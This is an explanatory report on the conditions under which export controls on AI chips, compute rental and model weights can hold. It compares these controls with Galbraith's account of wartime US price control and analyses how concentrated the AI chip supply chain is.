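# Conditions for effective controls on AI compute supply and model access

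## Chips, compute and model access, and what it means for a control to hold

Controls on AI compute and model access are rules about who may buy AI chips, who may rent time on them, and who may use the strongest models. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, are the processors that train and run AI models, and "compute" is the computing power they supply. Governments impose many of these controls through export licences. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these licences. Companies set other controls themselves, for instance when an AI developer refuses customers in certain countries.

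A model needs compute for both training and deployment. To train it, developers run a very large amount of data through it and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips working together. After they deploy it, answering each user's question takes a little more compute.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. A seller can withhold a chip because it is a physical object, whereas anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, a large cluster draws too much power to hide easily, and few firms can make the parts. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) makes the same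 case but adds that better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, so a control on chips can weaken over time even if nobody breaks it.

### How a chip reaches a user

A chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD usually owns no factory. It sends its circuit designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies. The best known is TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon discs, called wafers, using lithography machines, which project a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals and gases then etch the pattern into the layer beneath. The foundry repeats this for dozens of layers, which takes months. The finest patterns need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which come from the Dutch company ASML.

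The logic chip cut from the wafer does the calculations. It sits idle much of the time unless data reaches it fast enough, so it needs memory very close by. Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory, and packaging then joins those stacks to the logic chip on a shared base. Some foundries do the packaging themselves, while others leave packaging and testing to specialist firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addresses these firms separately from the foundries.

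A server maker mounts several finished chips in a machine with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. A data-centre operator buys such servers by the thousand, wires them into a cluster and supplies the electricity. An operator that rents its cluster to others is a cloud provider. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on clusters they own or rent, and customers use the finished models through an app or a programming interface. The roles overlap a good deal. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and develops models.

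A government can attach a rule to any of these stages. US rules on AI hardware dealt mainly with logic chips until December 2024, when the government extended them to memory, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes. Much of the manufacturing happens outside the United States, and the US government regulates it through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, the US claims authority over goods made wholly abroad if they are the direct product of US technology or software, or if they are made with US-designed equipment. A Taiwanese foundry may therefore need a US licence to ship a chip from Taiwan.

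### Owning, renting, using a model and holding its weights

A person can benefit from an AI chip without possessing one. Four arrangements are common, and they leave the supplier with very different amounts of power after the deal.

| Arrangement | What the user has | What the supplier can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owning chips | The hardware, in a building of the user's choice | Refuse repairs, software updates and further sales |
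| Renting chips | A right to run programs on someone else's hardware for a time | End the contract |
| Using a model through a company's servers | An account that sends requests and receives outputs | Refuse requests, keep logs, close the account |
| Holding a model's weights | A file that runs on any suitable hardware | Almost nothing |

Renting chips has caused the most legal trouble. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without moving the hardware. According to Heim and colleagues, a data-centre operator can normally see the number and type of chips in use, the hours of use, and the volume of internet traffic. This information can help distinguish training from everyday use of a model, but it does not reveal the purpose of the work.

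Weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), they are the valuable part of a model because the architecture and supporting code are often public, or far easier for a rival to reconstruct than new weights are to train. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Published weights cannot be recalled, and they are harder to control than smuggled chips, which wear out and have to be housed somewhere, because a file can be copied repeatedly at almost no cost. The 2025 framework also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Bureau removed this requirement in November 2026.

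### Price ceilings, allocation controls and denial controls

A price ceiling is a legal maximum price. In April 1942, for example, the US Office of Price Administration ordered most sellers to charge no more than their highest price of the previous month. The rule limits only the price, so anyone may still buy.

An allocation control uses priorities or quotas, rather than price, to determine who receives a scarce good. In 1942 the US War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which divided steel, copper and aluminium among the agencies that ran war production and essential civilian industry. The board wanted each agency to receive some of these materials, and was deciding how much and in what order.

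A denial control keeps a good or service from particular buyers, countries or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) is the leading example for AI. It required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to China and set a policy of refusing most applications.

Real rules mix these types. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the framework of January 2025 barred exports to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, capped exports to about 120 other countries, and exempted 18 allies. It therefore combined denial, through the bar, with allocation, through the caps. One part could work while the other fails, which is a reason to judge them separately.

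### Four tests of whether a control holds

People who disagree about whether chip controls "work" are often measuring different things. Four tests cover most of what they have in mind:

- Compliance: do the people and firms that the rule binds obey it?
- Leakage: what share of the supply reaches buyers or uses that the rule forbids, or changes hands above the legal price?
- Duration: how long does the effect last before new suppliers, substitutes or political fatigue wear it away?
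- Final aim: does the rule bring about the result for which the government imposed it?

Even a small leakage rate can let through a large number of chips. Suppose that manufacturers ship two million chips in a year and 2 per cent of them reach forbidden buyers. That rate would be very good for a price control, but it amounts to 40,000 chips, and Heim and colleagues put the number needed to train an advanced system in 2024 at tens of thousands. For a denial control, how many chips the forbidden buyer needs therefore matters much more than the size of the whole market.

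The final aim is the hardest to check, partly because governments state several. The 2022 rule was meant to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips and to develop AI for weapons, military planning and surveillance. Outsiders can estimate chip shipments, but they cannot easily see whether a weapons laboratory is running fewer simulations. Aims also change, so a sale that counts as a failure under the 2022 aims can count as a success under later ones. When the US government relaxed its policy in January 2026, it argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* that controlled sales to China would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

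An export control can keep advanced chips out of prohibited hands and still fail to stop the AI development it was meant to prevent. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that, before November 2026, an exporter needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a company headquartered in China wherever that company operated. Yet Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad, some of them in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). WilmerHale quotes older official guidance that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules. For example, an exporter could sell to a permitted data centre, which would keep the chips and rent them to a Chinese AI developer. On the reading that this guidance encouraged, everyone would have complied, but the developer could still train its model.

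### Why consent changes the conditions

A wartime price ceiling and an export ban both interfere with a sale that two parties would otherwise make. Unlike a ban, a ceiling offers the buyer a lower price, provided the shop still has stock, and so a reason to report a shopkeeper who overcharges. The buyer and seller also live under the same government, which can fine either of them and appeal to a shared cause with an end in sight. Wartime black markets still existed, but the authorities could enforce ceilings fairly well if there were enough goods and most of the public thought they were shared fairly.

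A buyer barred by an export ban gains nothing by complying with it. That buyer lives under a different government, which may well want the purchase to succeed, and usually breaks no law at home by evading the ban. The country that imposes the ban can punish only the sellers and middlemen within its reach. The ban's success therefore depends on how many sellers there are, how easily permitted buyers can resell, how large a premium the barred buyer will pay, and how soon a substitute arrives, rather than on buyers' public spirit. American industry worried about substitutes from the start. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which answers public comments on the first rule, a member of Congress passes on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American ones. The agency replied that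 it shared the concern about unilateral controls.

Extra output also does more for a price ceiling than for a ban. Under a price ceiling, it relieves the shortage that sends people to the black market. It does little for a ban, because more chips in permitted hands can give middlemen more to divert, and more chips from a supplier outside the ban defeat it.

How much notice a government gives before a rule takes effect depends on who has to cooperate. When companies asked the Bureau for more, it replied in 2023 that a six-month delay to the first rule would have helped firms comply, but would also have let Chinese users buy key chipmaking tools and stockpile supercomputer parts. The January 2025 framework also applied to friendly countries, and the Bureau gave firms four months to study the rule and comment on it before they had to comply.

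Consent still matters to an export ban, but it has to come from the chip companies that lose sales and the allied governments whose firms make the chipmaking equipment and memory chips.

### US chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The first rule took effect in stages on October 7, 12 and 21, 2022, and restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. On October 25, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a broader rule, effective November 17, that covered more countries because Chinese entities had obtained restricted goods through third countries (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). The worldwide licensing framework took effect on January 13, 2025, with compliance due from May 15. On May 13, two days before that deadline, the new administration announced that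 it would withdraw the framework and had told officials not to enforce it, though the older restrictions on Chinese companies stayed in force (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. On November 19, 2026, BIS published a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries, which took effect the same day and formally rescinded the January 2025 framework.

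## Why few sellers made wartime price controls easier

The best-known argument that few sellers make a market easier to control comes from John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who ran price control at the US Office of Price Administration (OPA) from April 1941 to May 1943. Before the war, most economists thought price controls unworkable or unwise, according to *The Theory of Price Controls* (Laguerodie and Vergara, 2008). Galbraith began with a cautious plan to control only selected prices. He came to think that economists had undervalued price control as an emergency measure, and explained why in an article, *Reflections on Price Control* (1946), and later in a book, *A Theory of Price Control* (1952).

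A firm with few rivals has the power to raise its prices. Galbraith found that this power made his job of controlling prices simpler, although one might expect such firms to give a price-fixer the most trouble.

### How few sellers helped the price-fixer

When a price ceiling is below the market price, buyers want more than sellers supply, so some go without. If thousands of small sellers deal with strangers, the goods go to whoever comes first or offers the seller something extra. A large steel company knew its customers and could choose how much each received, for instance by cutting every order by a fifth. In a passage quoted in *Convergence on inflation and divergence on price control among post Keynesian pioneers* (Chirat and Clerc, 2023), Galbraith called this informal control by the seller "frequently the effective equivalent of rationing". He thought the government had to formally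 ration goods from competitive markets as well as control their prices, and he judged some of these goods, such as fresh vegetables, practically impossible to control.

Later research on peacetime industries gives the idea some support. *The Theory and the Facts of How Markets Clear* (1987) reviews evidence that prices in some industries fail to adjust for long periods, and attributes this largely to what sellers know about their customers. A seller who knows how much each customer normally uses can ration a short supply without raising the price.

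Fewer firms are also easier to monitor. In December 1942 Galbraith told a class of Office of Price Administration staff that control had been simplest where there were the fewest firms and had grown more complex as the number rose. His lecture, in the agency's *A Manual of Price Control* (1943), contrasts steel, copper and aluminium, where the technical work was fairly easy, with the recycled metals in the same industries, where many firms competed and the work was hard. One reason is that an inspector can read every invoice from ten firms but has to sample those from ten thousand. The firms also restrain each other, probably because everyone in a small group notices when one breaks the rules. Galbraith added that the same principles held for priorities and allocations, which is important for AI chips because an export ban is also a rule about who gets the goods.

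When an industry has only a few large firms, they set the price and buyers accept it or go without, so officials can concentrate on the sellers. In an open market with many dealers, a buyer who is short of material can bid up the price, so officials have to police buyers as well.

Controls were also easier because firms with power over their prices seldom changed them. An extract from the book, reproduced in *John Kenneth Galbraith on Price Controls* (2013), gives several reasons. Frequent changes might break a tacit understanding between rivals. Customers might object to a change, and so might the Department of Justice, which enforces antitrust law. Changing prices also took money and effort. So when a ceiling arrived, buyers and sellers already knew the price and all its discounts and special deals, and the government only had to tell them to continue. Galbraith was tempted to state as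 a theorem that "it is relatively easy to fix prices that are already fixed".

American steel fits this description closely. When the banker J. P. Morgan formed U.S. Steel in 1901, the company controlled two-thirds of American steelmaking capacity. According to the history site Bunk, U.S. Steel set American steel prices for the next six decades, raising its price last in a boom and cutting it last in a slump. When the government froze steel prices in 1941, it took over the price setting that a private company had done for forty years.

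Sellers can also price by habit in crowded markets. Many retailers added a customary percentage to what they had paid, and Galbraith found that this too made prices easier to control. But in his 1942 lecture he complained that OPA controlled shops too weakly and had too many rules for them, so habit probably did not make up for the difficulty of controlling so many sellers.

Galbraith identified two other advantages in the 1946 article that have little to do with the number of sellers. First, shortages did not immediately follow the price ceilings because the country held large stocks in 1942. For most of that summer, shops sold from inventory and ran short of very few goods. Second, many producers could raise output at constant or falling unit cost, so they could tolerate a frozen price. Some of OPA's early success probably came from these conditions rather than from the structure of the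 industries it controlled.

Galbraith told his class that one of the hardest policy questions OPA faced was whether to make control easier by reducing the number of firms it dealt with. It could have worked through trade associations or forced firms to merge, as he said Germany had done in the First World War. OPA instead left the structure of competition as it was. Galbraith thought this had complicated the work somewhat but was a reasonable compromise, because a wartime government had time to merge only a small number of firms and because monopolies tended to be unproductive. He also warned that concentration "organizes opposition", because a few large firms can resist a government together more easily than many small ones can.

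### Steel mills and scrap dealers

Galbraith wrote, for example, that OPA controlled the prices of all steel mill products with far less manpower and trouble than it needed for steel scrap, although the scrap trade was worth far less. Scrap is waste metal from factories, railways and wrecked cars, which steelmakers melt down and reuse. It reached the mills through dealers and brokers.

The Office of Price Administration's ceiling order, *Iron and Steel Scrap* (1942), shows that much of the effort went into setting separate prices for different places and grades. The government had issued the first version in April 1941. By June 1942 the order listed a price for the standard grade at almost 40 places, from $20 a ton at Pittsburgh to $14.50 at Seattle. It then listed amounts to add or subtract for about 30 other grades, and a separate appendix covered railway scrap. A dealer elsewhere had to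 work out which listed place gave him the highest price after freight.

These complications gave dealers ways around the ceiling. At Pittsburgh, machine-shop turnings had a ceiling of $16 a ton, $4 below the standard grade. A dealer could label them standard grade and charge $20, and a mill that badly needed metal had no reason to complain. The order banned such "upgrading". It also limited a mixed load in one vehicle to the price of its cheapest grade, which removed the profit from hiding poor scrap under good.

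A mill could also get around the ceiling by paying extra for scrap and calling the extra money a broker's commission. OPA capped the commission at 50 cents a ton for most grades and forbade brokers to share it. Mills might then hire a scrap dealer and pay him a salary instead, so another clause barred a mill that did this from trading with the dealer's firm unless OPA had approved the arrangement. The ceiling applied to buyers as well as sellers, and both had to keep detailed records of every transaction for at least a year. OPA amended the order six times between mid-March and mid-June 1942.

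All this fits Galbraith's account, but scrap differed from mill products in more than the number of sellers. Its quality was harder to judge, which made upgrading possible. The ceiling also seems to have been too low to bring out enough scrap. TIME reported that steelmakers would need 30 million tons in a year, and that officials expected a $20 ceiling to produce 5 million tons less than that. The officials proposed making mills buy a sixth of their scrap from remote areas and pay the freight, which could add $14 a ton. A shortfall that large would strain even a market with three sellers. Galbraith's comparison also rests on his own testimony, and the passage gives no count of staff or violations. The small number of steelmakers probably explains a good part of the difference in effort, but nobody can tell how much from this one pair of goods.

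Steel prices were easy to control, but controlling them did little to hold down prices elsewhere. TIME's *Freeze in Steel* quotes a New York business newspaper's finding that commodity prices in general had risen for a sixth straight week despite the steel order, although other indexes held steady or fell slightly.

### Whether the largest companies complied

Galbraith was judging his own work. In *The Response of the Giant Corporations to Wage and Price Controls*, the economic historian Hugh Rockoff (1981) later examined a sample of court cases between OPA and large corporations, along with the monographs that former administrators wrote about their wartime work. He concluded that the giant corporations had a good record of compliance.

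Both kinds of evidence probably make the large companies look more compliant than they were. A court case exists only where officials found a violation and decided to sue, and a large company has lawyers who can settle early or keep it within the letter of a rule. The administrators had reason to remember their programme as a success. Still, a large company that openly ignored the ceilings would have been hard to miss, and Rockoff does not go so far as to claim that large firms never cheated.

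His more important finding is that the good record depended on two other sets of wartime rules, one on allocating materials and one on wage bargaining. Allocation mattered because a steel company that may sell to anyone at the ceiling price will hear from buyers who want to pay more. Once the government tells it whom to supply, as it did under the Controlled Materials Plan, the company has little uncommitted steel to offer them.

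Wartime limits on wage bargaining prevented much of the wage pressure that could have pushed price ceilings up. Chirat and Clerc explain that Galbraith thought that in peacetime, a large firm facing strong demand had little reason to resist a union's wage claim, because it expected its rivals to give way too and all of them to raise their prices. Under a ceiling, the firm cannot pass the wage increase on, so it must either refuse the claim or press the government for a higher price. If several firms press at once, the government will probably raise the ceiling.

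The government was also prepared to take over companies in labour disputes. Rockoff notes that at least a third of the 100 largest corporations had a plant, a subsidiary or the whole firm seized. Corporations' compliance with price ceilings under these conditions was not purely voluntary, and it is weak evidence of how a concentrated industry would behave under a price rule alone.

Rockoff also cites 1946 press reports of a black market in cars. It arose even though only a handful of companies made cars in the United States. A manufacturer can keep to its own list price, but it has much less control over what a dealer or first owner charges the next buyer.

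### Lerner's and Colander's objections

The economist Abba Lerner shared much of Galbraith's view of what causes inflation but rejected price controls as a normal policy tool. Chirat and Clerc reconstruct the disagreement from both men's writings. Lerner's main objection was that a ceiling holds down the price without reducing excess demand. People who cannot buy the controlled good spend their money on other goods, whose prices then rise. The government controls those prices too, and controls can spread across the whole economy without addressing the original cause.

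Lerner also thought the result unfair. If price does not decide who gets a scarce good, something else must, and that will shut some people out. A rationing office, however large, cannot know what each family needs. High prices also exclude people, but Lerner thought a price at least lets each buyer judge what the good is worth to him.

Galbraith accepted that the excess demand remained, and said the war economy, which he called a "disequilibrium system", depended on it. But he argued that open inflation is more dangerous than suppressed inflation. When prices rise openly, workers ask for higher wages, which add to demand and raise prices again, with no obvious stopping point. A price ceiling keeps this loop from starting and limits the damage to the current shortage. In the 1942 lecture he defended shortages as a deliberate choice. He argued that a worker who finds empty shelves can see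 that the goods have gone to the war, while one who finds full shelves and prices beyond his reach will try to raise his income.

Lerner largely agreed about controls in a total war, and the two men disagreed mainly about peacetime. In April 1946 he joined 54 other economists, including Paul Samuelson and Frank Knight, in urging Congress to keep general controls for another year, and in 1949 he wrote that wartime controls had greatly reduced the inequality of real incomes.

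The fairness objection still has some force against the claim about few sellers, because having few sellers makes informal rationing orderly without making it fair. Under a coupon system, the government at least decides openly who is entitled to what. A steel company that shares out its output informally can favour old or large customers, and a new firm with no record of past orders has nobody to appeal to.

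David Colander criticized the theory on different grounds in *Galbraith and the Theory of Price Control* (1984), arguing that the distinction between flexible competitive prices and rigid administered ones is irrelevant to a theory of price control. Chirat and Clerc, who report his argument, strongly doubt it. They reply that Galbraith wanted a theory officials could use, and that he prescribed formal rationing alongside the price ceiling where competition was strong, and a schedule of prices that officials could adjust as the shortage grew or shrank in concentrated industries.

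Colander's view has some merit. By Galbraith's own later account, the selective controls of 1941 did not contain inflation well, and the general ceiling of 1942, which covered competitive and concentrated industries alike, worked much better. The number of sellers in each industry may well be secondary when the goal is to hold down the general level of prices, but the scrap order is fairly strong evidence that it affects how many inspectors a particular market needs. A government that wants to restrict one product, such as an AI chip, has a problem closer to that of policing a particular market.

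### Losing a margin and losing a sale

A price ceiling reduces a company's profit on each sale, while a denial control prevents the sale altogether. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000. A ceiling of $25,000 cuts the manufacturer's profit from $20,000 to $15,000. A ban on selling to one country eliminates the whole $20,000, unless a permitted buyer will pay the same price for the chip. While chips are scarce, such a buyer exists, so obeying the ban costs the manufacturer very little. Once supply catches up with permitted demand, every refused order is lost profit. A company's compliance during a shortage is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

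Galbraith's point that a few firms are easier to watch than many applies to a ban better than his other mechanisms do. Officials can inspect the order books of three chip designers much more easily than those of three thousand, and Galbraith extended the point from prices to allocations. Informal rationing applies only partly. A manufacturer that knows its customers can turn away a barred one, but the firm that places an order may not be the one that uses the chips.

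Under an export ban, the price-related advantages mostly disappear. Buyers and sellers have no familiar price to keep using, and the manufacturer no longer controls who starts the bargaining, because a barred buyer can make an offer to anyone who already owns the chips. The market then resembles the one for scrap more than the one for mill steel. Even under a price ceiling, some buyers gain from breaking the rule, as sellers do. Econlib's *Price Controls* points out that a black-market price can rise above the free-market price, because the buyers are unusually desperate and both sides want compensation for the risk of a penalty. A buyer with no legal source has at least as much reason to pay such a price.

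Galbraith's warning about organised opposition probably applies more strongly to an export ban than to a price ceiling. A company has more reason to lobby when it loses a whole country's orders than when it loses part of its margin, and where there are only two or three such companies, each is large enough to lobby the government alone.

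## How concentrated the supply of frontier compute is

Several stages of the AI chip supply chain are more concentrated than American steelmaking was in 1901, when U.S. Steel held two-thirds of the country's capacity. The best figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip shipments from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) covers the whole chain, and the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* describes it for competition authorities. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* reports Epoch AI's estimates for chip designers in the second quarter of 2026.

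| Stage | Main suppliers | Latest share | Main location | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | All machines | Netherlands | Epoch AI |
| Leading-edge foundry | TSMC | Nearly all AI chips | Taiwan | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most of the supply; SK Hynix alone over half | South Korea | OECD |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Nearly all capacity for its CoWoS method | Taiwan | Epoch AI |
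| Chip design | Nvidia, Google | 62.5% and 25.4% of compute shipped, April to June 2026 | United States | Hindustan Times |
| Server assembly and distribution | Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn, Quanta and many others | Spread over many firms | Many countries | |
| Ownership of chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of compute at the end of 2025 | United States | Epoch AI |

The compute shares are measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second with the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s, though relative speed on real work can differ. Most of the underlying estimates have a 90 per cent confidence interval whose upper end is about twice its lower end. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon, but even Nvidia's 62.5 per cent share is too uncertain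 to justify the decimal place.

### Making the chip

Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines, but the OECD notes that neither has got extreme ultraviolet technology to work commercially. ASML relies on a few specialist suppliers. It bought the firm that supplied its light sources and took a 24.9 per cent stake in the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes optical parts. An embargo on ASML's machines limits how fast a country can add advanced chip plants, but machines already in place keep running as long as their owner can get parts and repairs.

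TSMC's share depends on how narrowly one defines the market. In 2024 it had over 60 per cent of all contract chipmaking and about 90 per cent of the most advanced work, according to figures the OECD collects, and TSMC's leadership put its share of AI chips at 99 per cent. That last figure now looks a little high. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain, made up roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, so TSMC's share by number of chips was probably closer to 94 per cent. The difference matters a good deal for how much leverage TSMC's position gives a government.

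High-bandwidth memory has three makers, all of which belonged to a cartel of at least ten producers that fixed the price of ordinary computer memory between 1998 and 2002. The OECD thinks such collusion is less likely at the leading edge, where products change fast and one firm is often well ahead, and more likely once a product becomes a standard commodity. A small group of sellers can coordinate for its own purposes as well as the government's.

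TSMC also packages the chips, using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor package simpler chips, but foundries have taken more of the packaging of the most advanced chips in-house. A typical Nvidia or Google chip therefore depends on TSMC for both fabrication and packaging.

These stages also have few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity and of high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic output. Packaging and memory orders are therefore a much better guide to global AI chip production than foundry orders, most of which are for phones and other products. Memory and packaging capacity has also been short, which adds to the power of whoever allocates it.

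Chip design software is a less complete chokepoint. The OECD reports that three companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Arm, hold more than 60 per cent of that market and 70 per cent of the market for ready-made circuit designs.

### Chip design is spreading to more firms

Nvidia accounted for over 66 per cent of AI computing power in use at the end of 2025. Its share of new shipments in the second quarter of 2026 was 62.5 per cent, but the two figures measure different things and do not by themselves show a decline. Google's growth is clearer. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter, according to Josh You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

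Contracts for future supply have shifted further away from Nvidia. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports an estimate by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan that Nvidia has 39 per cent of future computing agreements with leading AI developers, down from more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025. These agreements cover only one group of customers, and some may never result in chip deliveries.

Other cloud companies design chips too. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports a projection that shipments of custom chips will grow 44.6 per cent in 2026, compared with 16.1 per cent for the graphics chips that Nvidia and AMD sell on the open market. Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first custom chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

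Nvidia kept customers partly because developers had written their programs around its CUDA software, and moving to another chip meant months of rewriting. One AI developer told JPMorgan that getting its models running on AMD chips used to take six to twelve months and now takes three days, because newer AI models do the engineering. This is one firm's account, but if it is typical, a large market share gives Nvidia less power over its customers now than it did in 2024.

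This spread only slightly reduces the US government's reach, because Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Broadcom are all American, and TSMC makes the chips of all five large cloud companies. A chip that never leaves its designer's own data centres is also easier to track than one that Nvidia sells to a server maker. That advantage is shrinking for TPUs. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, describes how in October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy them, and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them.

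### After the sale

More companies become involved once a finished chip leaves the factory. Server makers in the United States, Taiwan and elsewhere build it into machines, and distributors and resellers pass many of those machines on. Resale is easiest at this stage of the supply chain. TSMC knows how many chips it made for Nvidia, but neither company necessarily knows which building a given chip is in a year later. The steel trade was similar in 1942, with a few mills at one end and a great many scrap dealers at the other.

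Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Google held the most, mainly because of its own TPUs.

Owners outside the five largest cloud firms held the remaining 29 per cent, or nearly 6 million of the about 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. An advanced training run in 2024 needed tens of thousands. Even if officials could account for every chip that the five firms own, the rest would be enough for a hundred clusters of 50,000.

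Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had access to fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI researcher's best guess. Google, Microsoft and Amazon supply most advanced cloud computing, so a rule about who may rent chips would reach much of the market through these three companies.

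### Few firms, and rather more countries

Officials have fewer order books to read when there are fewer firms, but the number of governments that have to agree depends on how many countries those firms are based in. The two numbers often differ. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory, two South Korean and one American. Chip design has gained several serious competitors in three years, but China is the only new country among them.

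Most AI compute in use is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American share of high-performance AI compute at around 75 per cent in 2025 and the European Union's at less than 5 per cent.

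No single country hosts all the chokepoints in production. The lithography machines come from the Netherlands, the foundry work and packaging from Taiwan, most of the memory from South Korea, and most of the designs from the United States. The US government can claim authority over much of this through the foreign direct product rule, but Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean officials are the ones who can enter the factories. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, which will reduce the danger from a blockade of Taiwan much more than they reduce customers' dependence on TSMC.

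### Comparison with nuclear goods

Export controls on nuclear equipment are the usual precedent for denying a technology to buyers who want it. The governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate these controls, including those on dual-use goods, which also have civilian uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each of the group's dual-use goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. It concludes that the AI supply chain is more concentrated.

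Counting manufacturers ignores their size. If a good has 20 makers, one of them could still supply nearly all of it, and a fifty-ninth manufacturer may be only a workshop. The gap in manufacturing is so wide, though, that weighting by size would probably not close it. The larger problem with the comparison is the number of goods to control after manufacture. Chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, most for ordinary commercial use, and a control system that works for a modest number of specialised machine tools may not work for goods sold in the millions.

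Sastry and colleagues count concentration among the reasons compute is governable. They also list ways controls can fail, including diversion and "decoupling", in which the restricted country builds its own supply chain. Concentration encourages decoupling to some extent, since a country that depends on one foreign company has a reason to want a second source.

### From market share to leverage

In a standard model from trade economics, the harm to a buyer from losing its main supplier depends on two numbers. One is m, the share of the buyer's chip spending that goes to the suppliers it loses. The other is s, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the buyer switches between suppliers. If one supplier's price rises by 1 per cent relative to another's, the buyer's purchases from it fall by about s per cent relative to purchases from the other.

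When s is constant and greater than 1, losing those suppliers multiplies the buyer's cost of a given amount of useful compute by

(1 − m)^(−1/(s − 1))

To see why, let P be the buyer's overall cost per unit of useful compute when it chooses the cheapest mix. In this model, P raised to the power 1 − s is a sum with one term for each supplier, and a supplier's share of the buyer's spending is its term divided by the total. Removing suppliers with a combined share of m leaves 1 − m of the sum. Solving for the new P gives the formula.

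| Elasticity s | m = 0.7 | m = 0.9 | m = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

At s = 3, a buyer that loses suppliers that account for 70 per cent of its spending pays about 1.8 times as much for the same compute. At 90 per cent it pays 3.2 times as much, and at 99 per cent ten times. Leverage rises slowly at first and then very steeply, and at 100 per cent, as with ASML's machines, the formula gives an infinite cost. The dispute over TSMC's last few points of share therefore matters, because a 94 per cent share implies a factor of about 4 instead of the 10 implied by 99 per cent.

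The result depends most of all on the assumption that the remaining suppliers can expand as much as the buyer likes at unchanged prices, which does not fit advanced chips well. Sastry and colleagues call the supply chain "highly inelastic", meaning that output responds little to price. Suppose m = 0.9, s = 3 and the buyer's budget stays the same. If the remaining suppliers can expand freely, the buyer ends up with about 32 per cent of its former useful compute. If they cannot make any more chips, it ends up with about 3 per cent, and its extra spending only raises the price. This figure is below 10 per cent because, in the model, a mix of different chips is more useful than the same quantity of one kind. One barred buyer among many would probably end up between these figures, since it could outbid some of the remaining suppliers' other customers.

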